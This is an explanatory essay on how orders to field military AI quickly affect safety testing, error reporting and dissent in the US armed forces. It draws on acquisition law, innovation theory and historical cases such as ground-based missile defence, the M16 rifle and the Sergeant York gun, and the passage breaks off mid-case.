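# How orders to adopt AI quickly affect safety testing inside armed forces

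## What is an adoption mandate, and how do armed forces test new systems?

An adoption mandate is an order from the top of a defence organisation to field a technology by a deadline or at a set rate. In 2025 and 2026 the leaders of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, or DoD, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) gave such orders for artificial intelligence (AI). The alternative is gradual integration, in which each stage of adoption begins only after the results of the previous one are known. The choice affects safety because a force needs time to learn about a new system's faults, which it does mainly through tests, users' error reports and objections from people who know the system well.

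American law contains both approaches. The U.S. Code's *Middle Tier of Acquisition for Rapid Prototyping and Rapid Fielding* sets a goal for offices that buy proven equipment by the "rapid fielding" route: to begin production within six months of an approved requirement and finish fielding within five years. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* allows an office buying a major weapon to produce only a small first batch until testers have tried the weapon in realistic conditions, however long that takes. Congress wrote the rapid-fielding dates as objectives, so they bind less tightly than a direct order from a defence secretary, but offices still plan backwards from them as they would from such an order.

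An office can meet a deadline without weakening its tests by starting trials earlier, paying for more test vehicles or dropping a feature that is not ready. A shortened test, by contrast, has fewer trials or leaves out some of the conditions that the system will meet in use. Congress has allowed a version of shortened testing for special operations forces since 2014. Under a provision printed in the notes to the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may set up a rapid process in which an item gets an expedited operational assessment, and no deficiency may be "the determining factor" in whether to deploy it. But the commander must decide that the deficiency is acceptable for reasons of national security, and the command may buy only a limited quantity.

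When an official with the authority to waive a required test does so, the test does not take place. Testers can also lose their independence while every trial goes ahead on schedule. Even a long and realistic test is worth much less if the person who scores the results reports to the manager who needs a good score. A waiver is usually the easiest of these changes for an outsider to spot, since somebody has to sign it, but lost independence may leave no trace in the test plan.

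### One weapon's path through testing

When the Army buys a new armoured vehicle by the standard route, the vehicle first goes through developmental testing, in which the manufacturer and the programme office check whether it meets its technical specification. At this point, the programme manager can hold the vehicle back for repairs, as can the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a programme moves to its next phase. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental tests. Under the department's rules in *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoD, 2024), the under secretary approves the developmental test strategy of the largest programmes under such oversight and only advises on the rest.

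In operational testing, ordinary soldiers operate the vehicle instead of the company's engineers, to find out whether it would work in combat. Each service has its own agency for this testing. Before the first trial, the service must certify that the vehicle is ready, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, must approve the test plan and its budget in writing. This approval is DOT&E's strongest power, because without it the test cannot start, and without the test the Army cannot move to full production. DOT&E also decides how many vehicles the Army must buy for the trials. The manufacturer's employees may help conduct the trials only in jobs they would also do for the vehicle in war.

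Once the trials begin, DoD policy requires DOT&E to agree to any change in the plan, but a test leader who cannot reach DOT&E's representatives in time may run the changed event and inform them afterwards. If data are lost or corrupted, the test is incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement for them.

In live-fire testing, crews shoot at a vehicle with munitions it would probably face in combat, while it carries its normal load of fuel and ammunition. The U.S. Code requires these tests early enough in development for engineers to correct the design. The Secretary of Defense can waive them, but only by certifying to Congress that they would be "unreasonably expensive and impractical" and explaining how the department will judge the vehicle's survivability instead. During war or mobilisation, the President can suspend the requirement.

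DOT&E then writes a report giving its opinion on whether the operational testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the vehicle is effective and suitable for combat. The defence committees of Congress must receive the same text as the Secretary, who may attach comments but may not edit it. The law does not promise the public a copy. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded an explanation in August 2026 after DOT&E took all its public reports off its website.

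The last step is the decision to produce and field the vehicle in quantity, which the department may not make until the committees have the report. The U.S. Code does not require the report to be favourable, so an official can approve full production of a vehicle that DOT&E has found unsuitable for combat. The department can also decide to send early vehicles to combat units before the tests are over, in which case DOT&E reports "as soon as practicable" after that decision. Congress can veto fielding through its control of the money, but DOT&E cannot. It can only delay a major programme, sometimes for a long time, and embarrass its sponsors.

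### Why Congress created DOT&E

Before the 1970s the services largely judged their own weapons. As the National Academies recount, a 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told each service to set up a test command separate from the developers and eventual users of its weapons. These commands still reported to the chief of their own service, who was often the most important customer for the weapon being tested.

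Congress created DOT&E in 1983. In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an advocacy group that opposes recent cuts to the office, attributes the decision to M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and to the embarrassing tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Congress added live-fire testing in 1986, after a dispute over trials of the Bradley fighting vehicle.

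The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* protects the office's independence in several ways. The director must be a civilian, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. The President can dismiss the director but must give Congress the reasons. The director can take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, can see any department record needed for the work, and runs a staff independent of the officials who buy weapons. Each year the director must report to Congress on waivers of testing requirements and departures from test plans, along with any concerns they raise. The same law limits DOT&E to an advisory role in developmental testing, so its formal authority begins fairly late in a weapon's development.

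Congress amended this law in December 2025. The Secretary must now request enough money for the office to do its job, but the director must also keep operational testing aligned with the objectives of the acquisition system. How much the director's new duty limits independent testing depends on who interprets it.

Much of the procedure in the armoured vehicle's story is not in any statute. It is a set of non-statutory requirements, meaning rules that the department made for itself and that its own officials can waive. Below them sits guidance, which, as GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) points out, programmes are generally free to ignore. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress.)

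| Requirement | Where it rests | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|
| DOT&E's written approval of operational test plans for major programmes | Law | Congress |
| DOT&E's report to Congress before full production | Law | Congress |
| Live-fire tests before full production | Law | The Secretary, by certified waiver; the President, in war or mobilisation |
| Readiness review before an operational test | Department policy | The Pentagon |
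| DOT&E's agreement to changes during a test | Department policy | The Pentagon |
| A plan for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change, to check that what worked still works) | Department policy | The Pentagon |
| Test methods for AI from the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads AI adoption | Mostly guidance | The programme office, by not following it |

The difference began to matter in practice in May 2025, when the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to eliminate "any non-statutory or redundant functions" (quoted in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026) and to cut its civilian staff.

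AI systems depend more than most other systems on the bottom row of the table. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning documents a real one would have to produce. They found workable general rules for AI testing, but the controls that matter most for AI, such as records of where training data came from and checks on a model whose performance drifts, were scattered across supplementary documents, and each programme office had to interpret them for itself.

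### The middle tier of acquisition

The best argument for bypassing the standard route is that it is slow. In June 2025 GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. The average for a similar group in 2019 was 10 years, although the Pentagon had since rewritten its acquisition policy to emphasise speed. Programme offices often blame testing for their delays, but GAO's auditors agree only in part. They compare testing to the "canary in the coal mine" because, in their experience, the trouble usually starts with optimistic promises that tests later expose. They also criticise the Pentagon for bringing testers in too late to help with the design.

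The middle tier of acquisition, the faster route, has two branches. Rapid fielding, with its six-month and five-year targets, is for proven technology that needs little further development. Rapid prototyping is for new technology, and aims to produce a prototype within five years of an approved requirement that troops can demonstrate in an operational environment and keep using. The U.S. Code exempts both branches from the Pentagon's main manual for setting requirements and its overarching acquisition directive. A senior official of the service concerned usually makes the decisions. The programme manager can seek an expedited waiver of any regulation that adds delay "with little or no value", but must ask Congress for relief from a statute.

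The law still requires a process for demonstrating and evaluating performance on both branches. For middle-tier programmes on DOT&E's oversight list, DoD policy also makes an approved test strategy a condition of entry. The list is the weak point, because Congress has not written the middle tier into DOT&E's mandate and the office has to select programmes individually. As of February 2026 it had selected 15 of roughly 110, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which drew on GAO's audit. DOT&E staff warned the auditors that the services could use rapid routes to avoid tests that the law requires, but the auditors did not report a case in which a system had reached troops with an undetected fault.

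Much military AI is acquired through another route, designed for software, which requires a first usable version within a year of the first spending. Under the U.S. Code, such software is not a major programme unless a senior acquisition official designates it as one. DOT&E can still place it under oversight, but this is not automatic either.

### Error reports and dissent

Testing decreases or ends once a system is in service. The force then depends on error reports, meaning any record by a user, maintainer or tester that a system failed or nearly failed. The simplest is the maintenance record, where a mechanic logs a fault and its repair. If the design or manufacture seems to be at fault, the unit can send a deficiency report to the office that manages the equipment. An accident that injures someone or destroys property requires a mishap report to the service's safety organisation. Serious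 mishaps also lead to a safety investigation, which aims to prevent similar ones. Investigators can promise witnesses that the service will not use their statements to punish them, because a separate legal inquiry deals with blame.

Mishap rules classify events by injury and the cost of damage, which suits aircraft and vehicles better than software. If an AI system labels a bus as a missile launcher and the operator notices in time, there is no injury or damage, so the error may leave no record unless the operator chooses to write it down.

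The duty is firmer during testing. The U.S. Code requires DOT&E to report safety concerns from a major programme's operational tests to the programme manager in good time.

Dissent is a statement by someone inside the organisation, or by a supplier, that a system is not reliable enough for its planned use. A tester or officer normally raises it with the next superior in the chain of command, which works well enough when that superior has no stake in the answer. If that fails, the person can go to a member of Congress or to an inspector general, an official outside the chain of command who investigates complaints. Federal law forbids anyone to stop a service member from lawfully communicating with either, or to retaliate for it. Separate statutes protect civilian employees and contractors' staff. A supplier can also object through its contract or decline to sell.

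A mandate could affect how rigorously an armed force tests systems, how it reports errors, and how it treats dissent. Rigour is the easiest to check, because test plans can be compared with the trials actually run, and reports show who scored them. Error reports are harder to interpret, because their number can fall when a system improves or when busy units stop filling in the forms. Dissent is the hardest to measure, because an engineer who decides to keep quiet leaves no record, unlike one who complains to an inspector general.

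## Why might a deadline from the top change testing?

Researchers who study military innovation have mostly tried to explain why armed forces change the way they fight, and few have written about testing. But they disagree about who resists change and who knows enough to judge a new system, so their theories give different reasons to expect a deadline to help or harm testing.

### Who makes armed forces change?

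Many scholars trace the study of military innovation to Barry Posen's 1984 book *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, according to Griffin's *Military Innovation Studies* (2017). Posen compared Britain, France and Germany between the world wars and concluded that armed forces seldom make major changes unless civilians intervene. Civilians intervene when they fear a foreign threat, and they usually need the help of "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas. In Britain, ministers pushed the Royal Air Force to build up its fighter defences when most of its leaders preferred bombers.

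*Five Costs of Military Innovation* (Andrews and Macdonald, 2016) explains the resistance with an argument from Posen and the political scientist James Q. Wilson that people create organisations to reduce uncertainty, and change adds to it. War makes this worse. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation*, most forces go for years without a reliable test of their weapons or tactics, and even large exercises prove little. Officers facing a war may therefore prefer a poor doctrine that everyone knows to a better one that arrives at the last minute.

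If Posen is right, a mandate may be the only way to get a useful system into service, and some of the testing it cuts may have been obstruction. But civilians who overrule a service still need to know whether the system works, and they can hardly rely on the service to tell them. A sensible leader would cut the service's own reviews and protect an independent office such as DOT&E.

Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) reached a very different conclusion about peacetime, arguing that lasting change comes from respected senior officers who create a new career path, so that younger officers can specialise in the new way of fighting and still win promotion. The change is secure once those younger officers hold senior commands, which takes about a generation. Interwar carrier aviation is one of Rosen's cases. On this account, a deadline can deliver equipment within months but cannot produce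 colonels who have spent their careers with it. Such officers would be best placed to design a hard test and to argue with a supplier about the results. Without them, a force in a hurry has to rely on the developer's engineers.

A deadline's effect on testing also depends on resources. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build an innovation and the organisational capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. An order alone provides neither. If a leader sets a date and also pays for more testers and test ranges, the force may meet the date with its tests intact. If the leader cuts testing staff at the same time, as the Pentagon did at DOT&E in 2025, fewer people have to do the same work in less time, and the force will probably have to cut tests or miss the date.

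In a 2006 review of research on military innovation, Adam Grissom pointed out that the main theories all described innovation as starting at the top, although many innovations start with troops in the field. The German 88-millimetre gun was designed to shoot at aircraft, but crews in the Spanish Civil War used it against tanks. It became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War, although an army review in 1937 had dismissed it for that role. A mandate that gives a new tool to many troops could help them discover such uses sooner, along with the tool's faults.

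That benefit depends on soldiers reporting what they learn up the chain of command. Griffin describes work by Sergio Catignani on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggested that clever adaptation by small units can reduce the pressure on the whole army to learn. Soldiers who find a way round a faulty sensor may see no reason to report the fault to the office that could fix every sensor of that type.

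### Kuo's argument that innovation can weaken a force

These theorists mostly studied changes that worked. Rosen looked for harmful innovations in the American armed forces and reported finding no clear-cut case. Kendrick Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, argues that such cases exist and follow a pattern.

Kuo's theory in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (2021) concerns the gap between what a government asks of a military service and the money and people it provides. If missions grow or resources shrink, the service is under strain but can usually adapt in stages. If both happen at once, it faces what Kuo calls a "wicked mismatch". Politicians could close the gap by giving up commitments or spending more, but both are unpopular. A new way of fighting that seems to do more with less looks like a way to avoid both.

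Officers who fear that their service is failing become receptive to radical proposals. They interpret weak evidence favourably and start to reorganise before anyone has properly studied the critics' objections. Because money is short, the service pays for the new capability by cutting older ones. When war comes, the new capability may not work on its own, and the troops may have forgotten how to fight without it.

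Kuo's main case is the British army between the wars. The empire had grown from about a fifth of the world's land to a quarter, but within two years of the Armistice the army had shrunk from 3.5 million men to 350,000, and its budget was worth less than before the war. Two officers, J.F.C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, proposed to solve this with fast formations made up almost entirely of tanks, which would win battles with little help from infantry or artillery and cost less than the existing army.

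The army did test the idea. In a large 1927 exercise, an experimental mechanised force failed to take a piece of high ground because an ordinary infantry division marched overnight and got there first. A similar exercise in 1928 ended in stalemate. The director of the exercises said openly that he had designed them to show the force's limitations. In 1934, an unmechanised division defeated a larger mobile force by blocking its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns.

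Enthusiasts explained these results away. Liddell Hart concluded from the 1928 exercises that the force had contained too many vehicles other than tanks. He also complained that the umpires had overrated anti-tank guns, which were represented by flags and so were easy to add. Tank officers blamed the 1934 defeat on the commander. The last prewar design for the armoured division had one battalion of infantry. After much hard experience, the army eventually settled on four.

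Most of that experience came in North Africa. German troops pushed their anti-tank guns forward and lured British tanks onto them. The British often had more artillery, but their armoured units had not trained to use it against such guns. Between March 1941 and June 1942 the British repeatedly lost battles or won them with ruinous tank losses. Their results improved from July 1942 as commanders brought back the close cooperation of infantry and artillery that the army had practised in 1918.

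The German army had also considered radical ideas in the 1920s, including a guerrilla defence against invasion. The guerrilla plan failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929, so the army never adopted it and instead fitted tanks into its existing methods. Both armies ran trials with discouraging results, but only the Germans acted on them. Anyone who judged the British programme by the number of exercises completed would have thought it careful. This is a reason to ask how officials under any mandate interpret test results, as well as whether they run the tests.

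Kuo argues that poverty alone does not explain the British failure, because the Germans had even less experience with tanks and did better. Conservatism among officers does not explain it either, because British officers mostly accepted mechanisation and argued about its pace.

Other objections are harder to answer. Kuo directly tests the theory only on the British army. The German comparison shows that a healthier process was possible, but Kuo makes no prediction about whether forces under milder strain will innovate well or badly. Many factors also affect the outcome of a battle. By the Second Battle of El Alamein, in late 1942, the British had a new commander, almost two months of retraining and American Sherman tanks. The case is good evidence that a desperate organisation misreads its tests, but it is only indirect evidence about deadlines, because British enthusiasm for tanks developed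 over more than a decade with no order to meet a date.

In *The Innovation Gamble*, Magula (2026) explains the same history differently. Magula compares eight peacetime innovations, including British and German armour, and finds that whether each one lasted depended on whether the organisation tested the idea rigorously before spreading it, and whether it controlled the equipment, tactics and organisation that had to change together. If Magula is right, even a rich force can fail if it skips its tests. A mandate might then do harm by shortening the tests, but also do good by giving one leader the authority to make separate departments cooperate. However, Magula measures whether an innovation lasted, which is not quite the same as whether it won battles.

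There is also a serious case that moving slowly is the greater danger. Overy (2024), in *Military Innovation on the Global Stage*, reviews a book by Andrew Krepinevich whose subtitle states that disruptive military innovation "determines the fates of great powers". A force that falls behind may not get the chance to catch up. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article on American weapons programmes, accepts that technology helped the United States offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. It also gives examples of doubters who were wrong. In 1977, for instance, GAO criticised the satellite navigation programme that became GPS, partly because its future users had not formally established a need for it.

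### How people get used to faults

Kuo writes about generals and whole services, while research on organisational safety deals with the engineers and managers who sign off a particular system. Part of the explanation is ordinary psychology. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how people ask whether they *can* believe welcome evidence, but whether they *must* believe unwelcome evidence. The American military's "can-do" culture adds to this. In the Army's Future Combat Systems programme of the early 2000s, a RAND report found a belief that managers should stay positive and not dwell on problems, to keep people motivated. The Army spent at least $19 billion on the programme before it was cancelled.

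The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how the same thing can happen gradually, without anyone breaking a rule. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, past the rubber O-rings meant to seal it. Engineers had first found gas damage to an O-ring in 1981, after the second shuttle flight. They studied the damage and decided the safety margin was sufficient, and the flights continued. More damage followed, and each time the engineers and managers widened the range of what they considered acceptable. Vaughan called this process, in which repeated departures from a standard come to seem acceptable, the normalisation of deviance. On the eve of Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against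 flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers overruled the engineers.

Successful flights had made the risk look smaller than it was. Challenger was destroyed on the shuttle programme's twenty-fifth flight. A fault that destroys one flight in 25 on average has a more than one-in-three chance of causing no disaster in the first 24.

Deadlines can make skipping tests routine. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of the field, reports that people repeat routines that have helped them meet a target. If the target is a date, they repeat the routine that met it. An office that waives a test, delivers on time and sees no accident for a year learns to do without the test, and will need less persuading to waive the next one.

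Vaughan studied a civilian agency. Scott Sagan examined the American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found a long series of near misses, even though the forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. A test tape simulating such an attack was running when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

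Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact quickly and in ways nobody fully foresees. Extra safeguards can even cause such accidents, as the test tape nearly did. Learning from near misses might still reduce the danger, but Sagan thought this learning had firm limits. The cause of a near miss is often unclear, so each group can interpret it in its own favour. People who expect blame leave things out of their reports, and secrecy keeps the lessons from other units that need them.

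Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control centres and American aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work every day with surprisingly few disasters. On a carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can stop landings. Later writers in this school often mention a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck. The ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day its officers publicly commended the sailor.

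The two sides disagree about how much an organisation's culture can achieve. Sagan thinks a clean record may reflect luck or hidden close calls. The Berkeley group watched carrier crews at work and saw them admit mistakes. But those crews owe their reliability to years of repetition with equipment whose faults they know well, and troops ordered to adopt a new AI system have had no such practice. Even if the Berkeley group is right about carriers, a hurried force cannot count on the same protection in its first months with a system.

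### When is a test worth its delay?

Testing can also take so long that the delay does more harm than the faults it prevents. As a simple rule, an official should delay fielding a system if p × H is greater than D, where p is the chance that the system has a serious defect that the test would catch, H is the harm the defect would do in service, and D is the harm the delay would do.

Suppose the chance of a serious defect (p) is 0.1, the harm it would cause (H) is 50 and the harm from delaying to test (D) is 3, with H and D measured in the same unit, such as lives. The test prevents an expected harm of 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 3, so it is worth the delay. Now the defence secretary orders the force to field the system by a fixed date, and officials begin to treat D as 10. They skip the test because 5 is less than 10, although the system is no safer than it was the day before. The order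 has raised the value of p above which the test is worth running from 3/50, or 6%, to 10/50, or 20%. An official following this rule would field a system without the test even knowing that it had a nearly 20% chance of a serious defect.

Officials can also justify skipping the test without admitting that the deadline matters. If they persuade themselves that p is 0.05, the expected harm falls to 2.5 and the test no longer seems worth even a delay of 3. The engineers Vaughan described made this kind of error. An auditor would struggle to spot it because the paperwork would show an ordinary technical judgement.

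Sometimes the higher D reflects real harm to the force. If enemy drones are killing soldiers every week and a new jammer would stop half of them, more soldiers die with each week of testing. Delay may also harm the force if war is close, or if a rival is about to gain a lead that will be hard to reverse, though such leads are hard to measure and the people who estimate them often want a bigger budget. In other cases the extra 7 is only a penalty on the official, such as a lost promotion, a smaller budget or a public rebuke, and doesn't harm the force. One can usually tell which kind it is by considering what would happen if the secretary withdrew the order tomorrow. The drones would still kill soldiers, but the official's promotion would no longer be under threat.

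However, the secretary may have secret intelligence that D really is 10, which the official, who sees only the order, cannot check. The official's own view may also have been wrong. A tester may lose a career for passing a faulty system, but nobody blames the tester for soldiers who died waiting for a system that worked. Such a tester might treat D as 3 when its true value is 10, and a penalty of 7 for lateness would then correct the mistake. This is probably the best argument for mandates, and it is strongest in wartime, when the harm from waiting is large and easy to see.

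The rule can also favour a shorter test. Suppose half the test, with half the delay, would catch four-fifths of the defects that the full test would. The short test prevents an expected harm of 0.08 × 50 = 4 and loses 1.5 to delay, for a net gain of 2.5, compared with 2 for the full test. A deadline that made officials halve the test would do some good, as long as they dropped the least informative trials. Under pressure, they may instead drop the trials that the system is most likely to fail.

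### What to look for

If deadlines mainly distort judgement, the testing records of a force ordered to adopt AI quickly should differ from those of a force that has only cut waste.

| | If the deadline distorts judgement | If the deadline only removes waste |
|---|---|---|
| Test rigour | Waivers cluster just before the date. Officials drop the hardest conditions first, or change the pass mark after seeing the results. | Paperwork and waiting time shrink, but the hard trials go ahead. Troops find no more serious defects after fielding than before the mandate. |
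| Error reporting | Reports per hour of use fall, while repairs and accidents per hour do not. Reports rise again once the date has passed. | Reports per hour hold steady or rise at first, as new users find faults, then fall together with repairs and accidents. |
| Dissent | Fewer objections appear in official records and more reach inspectors general, Congress or the press. Critics lose posts or contracts more often than colleagues who did not object. | Objections arrive earlier and some of them change the design or the date. Critics' careers look like everyone else's. |

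The theories also differ about where a deadline should do the most harm. Horowitz's argument implies that it does little harm where money and testers arrive with it, and Posen's implies the same where the leader protects an independent test office. Kuo's suggests that the danger is greatest where a service is retiring older equipment to pay for the new system. If Vaughan is right, a single deadline may do little visible harm, but departures from testing standards will grow with each deadline that passes without an accident. The high-reliability researchers would expect error reporting to decline least in units that already reward it.

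## What happened when leaders required speed?

In four American programmes, leaders wanted a weapon in service sooner than the usual tests would allow. The President set the date for ground-based missile defence, and a defence secretary pushed through the MRAP armoured truck. The pressure to field the M16 rifle came mainly from a general fighting a war, while the Army wrote the timetable for its Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun into a contract. Only missile defence and the MRAP fit a strict definition of an adoption mandate. But auditors, testers and congressional investigators examined all four programmes, so we can compare what officials knew when they bought each weapon with what they found out later.

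### Ground-based missile defence

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to stop a small long-range missile attack from a country such as North Korea. Satellites and radars track the warhead, and a rocket based in Alaska or California carries a "kill vehicle" above the atmosphere, where it steers into the warhead at a combined speed of about 10 kilometres a second. In 2001 the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), the part of the Pentagon that develops the system, planned to build a test bed and deploy components as they became ready. On 17 December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that a first version would be working in 2004.

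According to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006), the Missile Defense Agency (MDA) originally planned eight steps. Engineers would assess the technology, finish the design and prove it in an end-to-end test with production-standard parts before anyone decided to build it. To meet the President's deadline, MDA did all of this at once, which it could do because the Pentagon had in effect deferred its acquisition regulations for the agency. MDA's director could change the programme's goals for cost, quantity and performance without asking a superior, and decided which cost increases were large enough to report to Congress.

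Before the order, the kill vehicle had hit its target in five of eight attempts. The most recent attempt failed six days before the President's announcement, when the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster. Even the hits proved less than they seemed to, because the defenders had advance information about each attack and none of the components had flown in the form that MDA was about to deploy (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Technical Realities*, 2004).

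The Union of Concerned Scientists opposed the deployment, and Thomas Christie, then the Pentagon's chief tester as head of DOT&E, had similar doubts. He wrote that even two more hits would leave limited confidence in the system, and that it was "not clear what mission capability will be demonstrated" before it went on alert. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, quotes this warning and GAO's April 2004 prediction that the system's effectiveness would be "largely unproven" when it went on alert. DOT&E had also recommended testing from more launch sites and against targets on more varied paths. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) found that MDA accepted most of DOT&E's advice but would not finish acting on much of it before September 2004.

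MDA had its first interceptors in place by the end of that month. In the next two launch attempts, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left the ground. The agency completed one of the six flight tests it had planned for the system in fiscal year 2005. By the end of that year it had fielded 10 interceptors, though it had hoped for up to 20. The first version of the missile defence system, which included ship-based defences, had cost about $7.7 billion, a billion more than planned, even though MDA had put off some of the work. GAO found that the agency still could not estimate how well the system would perform. MDA's own auditors found unclear design requirements and poorly controlled design changes, and could not be sure how reliable the interceptors were or how long they would last.

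The agency responded sensibly by slowing the test programme, having its quality chief report directly to the director and setting up free telephone lines for reporting problems. An interceptor of the deployed type first hit a target in September 2006, two years after the system went into service.

MDA then repeated the mistake with an improved kill vehicle. GAO (2009) warned that deliveries would come before test results. Both flight tests of the new model failed in 2010, when the agency was already well into producing 12 interceptors that carried it. It halted deliveries in 2011. The cost of the flight tests needed to confirm the new design rose from $236 million to about $1 billion, according to audit findings reproduced by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and 10 interceptors needed a refit. An older model missed in 2013, the third failure in a row. Air & Space Forces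 Magazine reported that the revised kill vehicle finally hit a target in June 2014.

By then the agency had a second deadline, set in 2013 when the Secretary of Defense promised 14 more interceptors by the end of 2017, for a total of 44. GAO recommended that the agency stop making the next version of the kill vehicle until one had hit a target. *More Problems with U.S. Missile Defense Interceptors*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes the Pentagon's reply that waiting "would unacceptably increase the risk to reaching the Secretary of Defense mandate". This is unusually direct evidence of a deadline taking priority over a test. Officials cited missing the date as itself the harm from delay (D in the previous section's rule). GAO also found that the agency had prioritized building new interceptors over repairing the ones already in their silos.

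The agency met the 2017 date, and later tests went better. In a successful 2019 test, covered by GAO's *Missile Defense* (2020), it fired two interceptors at one target. Government reviewers have disagreed about what the tests prove. DOT&E's report for 2015 described the interceptors as capable of defending the country against a limited attack, while GAO concluded in February 2016 that the flight tests were "insufficient to demonstrate that an operationally useful defense capability exists", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove*. North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in 2017, and supporters can reasonably say that a doubtful defence was better than none. No country has fired such a missile at the United States, so the system has never been used against a real attack.

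Correcting the problems has taken more than two decades and is not finished. The Pentagon cancelled a redesigned kill vehicle in 2019 after its cost more than tripled and its schedule slipped by over four years, Defense Daily reported. The Missile Defense Agency now wants to field a completely new interceptor by 2028. According to Defense News' *Next-gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky, watchdog says* (2024), the Government Accountability Office found that the agency planned to overlap design and production again, at a time when Congress was pressing for an earlier date.

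### The M16 rifle

The M16 began with civilians overruling a reluctant service, the kind of dispute Barry Posen described. The Army's ordnance officers valued long-range marksmanship and preferred the heavier M14. In 1963, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ended production of the M14 and approved the purchase of about 100,000 M16s, mainly as a stopgap. In late 1965, after heavy fighting in the Ia Drang valley, General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, urgently asked for M16s for his troops. The Army issued them in large numbers from 1966.

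The rifle had done well in early trials, but with different ammunition. In 1964 Du Pont told the Army that it could not mass-produce the original gunpowder to specification. The Army turned to Olin Mathieson, which supplied a "ball" powder, as Time's *Powder Pains* recounts. The new powder left more residue and made the rifle fire faster than its designer had intended, so it jammed more often and its parts broke sooner. The Army knew about the higher rate of fire before it sent large numbers of the rifles to war, but still let Colt, the manufacturer, use the old powder in acceptance tests of new rifles while troops received ammunition with the new one. The rifles that passed had been tested only with ammunition that many soldiers would never fire. Regression testing is meant to catch faults that a change like this introduces.

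Two other decisions made the jams worse. The Army did not chrome-plate the chamber (the part of the barrel that holds the cartridge), although it had plated the M14's. In Vietnam's humidity the bare steel corroded, and spent cartridge cases stuck in the chamber so the rifle could not eject them. Many soldiers also had no cleaning kit, and some had heard that the M16 hardly needed cleaning.

In 1966 and 1967 rifles jammed in firefights, and soldiers died beside weapons they had been trying to clear. The Army at first mostly blamed poor cleaning, an explanation that was partly right but also protected the officials who had chosen the powder. According to an account republished by the history site Bunk, soldiers went outside military channels and wrote to their parents, who sent the letters to members of Congress. These reports led the House Armed Services Committee to set up an inquiry under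 Representative Richard Ichord.

The inquiry published its findings in October 1967 in the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program*. The subcommittee most harshly criticized Army officials who had the authority to correct the ammunition but did not use it. Its members wrote that this failure "borders on criminal negligence" (quoted in *The AR-15 … the M-16*). No prosecutions followed, according to the popular historian Mark Carlson.

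The fixes were fairly simple. The Army added a heavier buffer to slow the rate of fire, plated the chambers and sent out cleaning kits with proper instructions. In 1967 the Pentagon ordered changes to every M16 in service, about 135,000 of them in Vietnam. This was about three years after the change of powder and more than a year after the Army began issuing the rifle in bulk. In the Army's own analysis, the modified rifle was roughly as reliable as the M14, though slightly more sensitive to dirt and neglect.

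Haste was only one cause of the rifle's problems. Westmoreland's request put the rifle in so many soldiers' hands before anyone had corrected it, but the powder decision came a year earlier, and the Army's dislike of the weapon had already cut short its normal development. McNamara had overruled the ordnance officers and then left them in charge of the ammunition. An independent test office might have noticed that Colt and the troops were using different powder, but Congress had not yet created one.

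### The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun

In 1977 the Army wanted a radar-guided gun on a tank chassis to protect its armoured units from Soviet helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Large Army weapons of the period took almost 12 years on average to enter service, but the Army planned to field this one in about six and a half. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), it planned to do so by having two companies compete for 29 months with very little supervision. Army managers visited each company for only two days every quarter. The companies had to use proven parts, which the Army expected to reduce risk. To save money, they could trade away any of 43 lesser requirements, and Ford Aerospace, the eventual winner, gave up night vision.

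The contract gave the Army the option to buy three annual batches of guns at fixed prices, and each option had a calendar deadline that applied regardless of the gun's progress. GAO credited the fixed prices with controlling costs. But officials who waited for test results risked losing a good price, and the Pentagon repeatedly cited the savings as a reason to continue.

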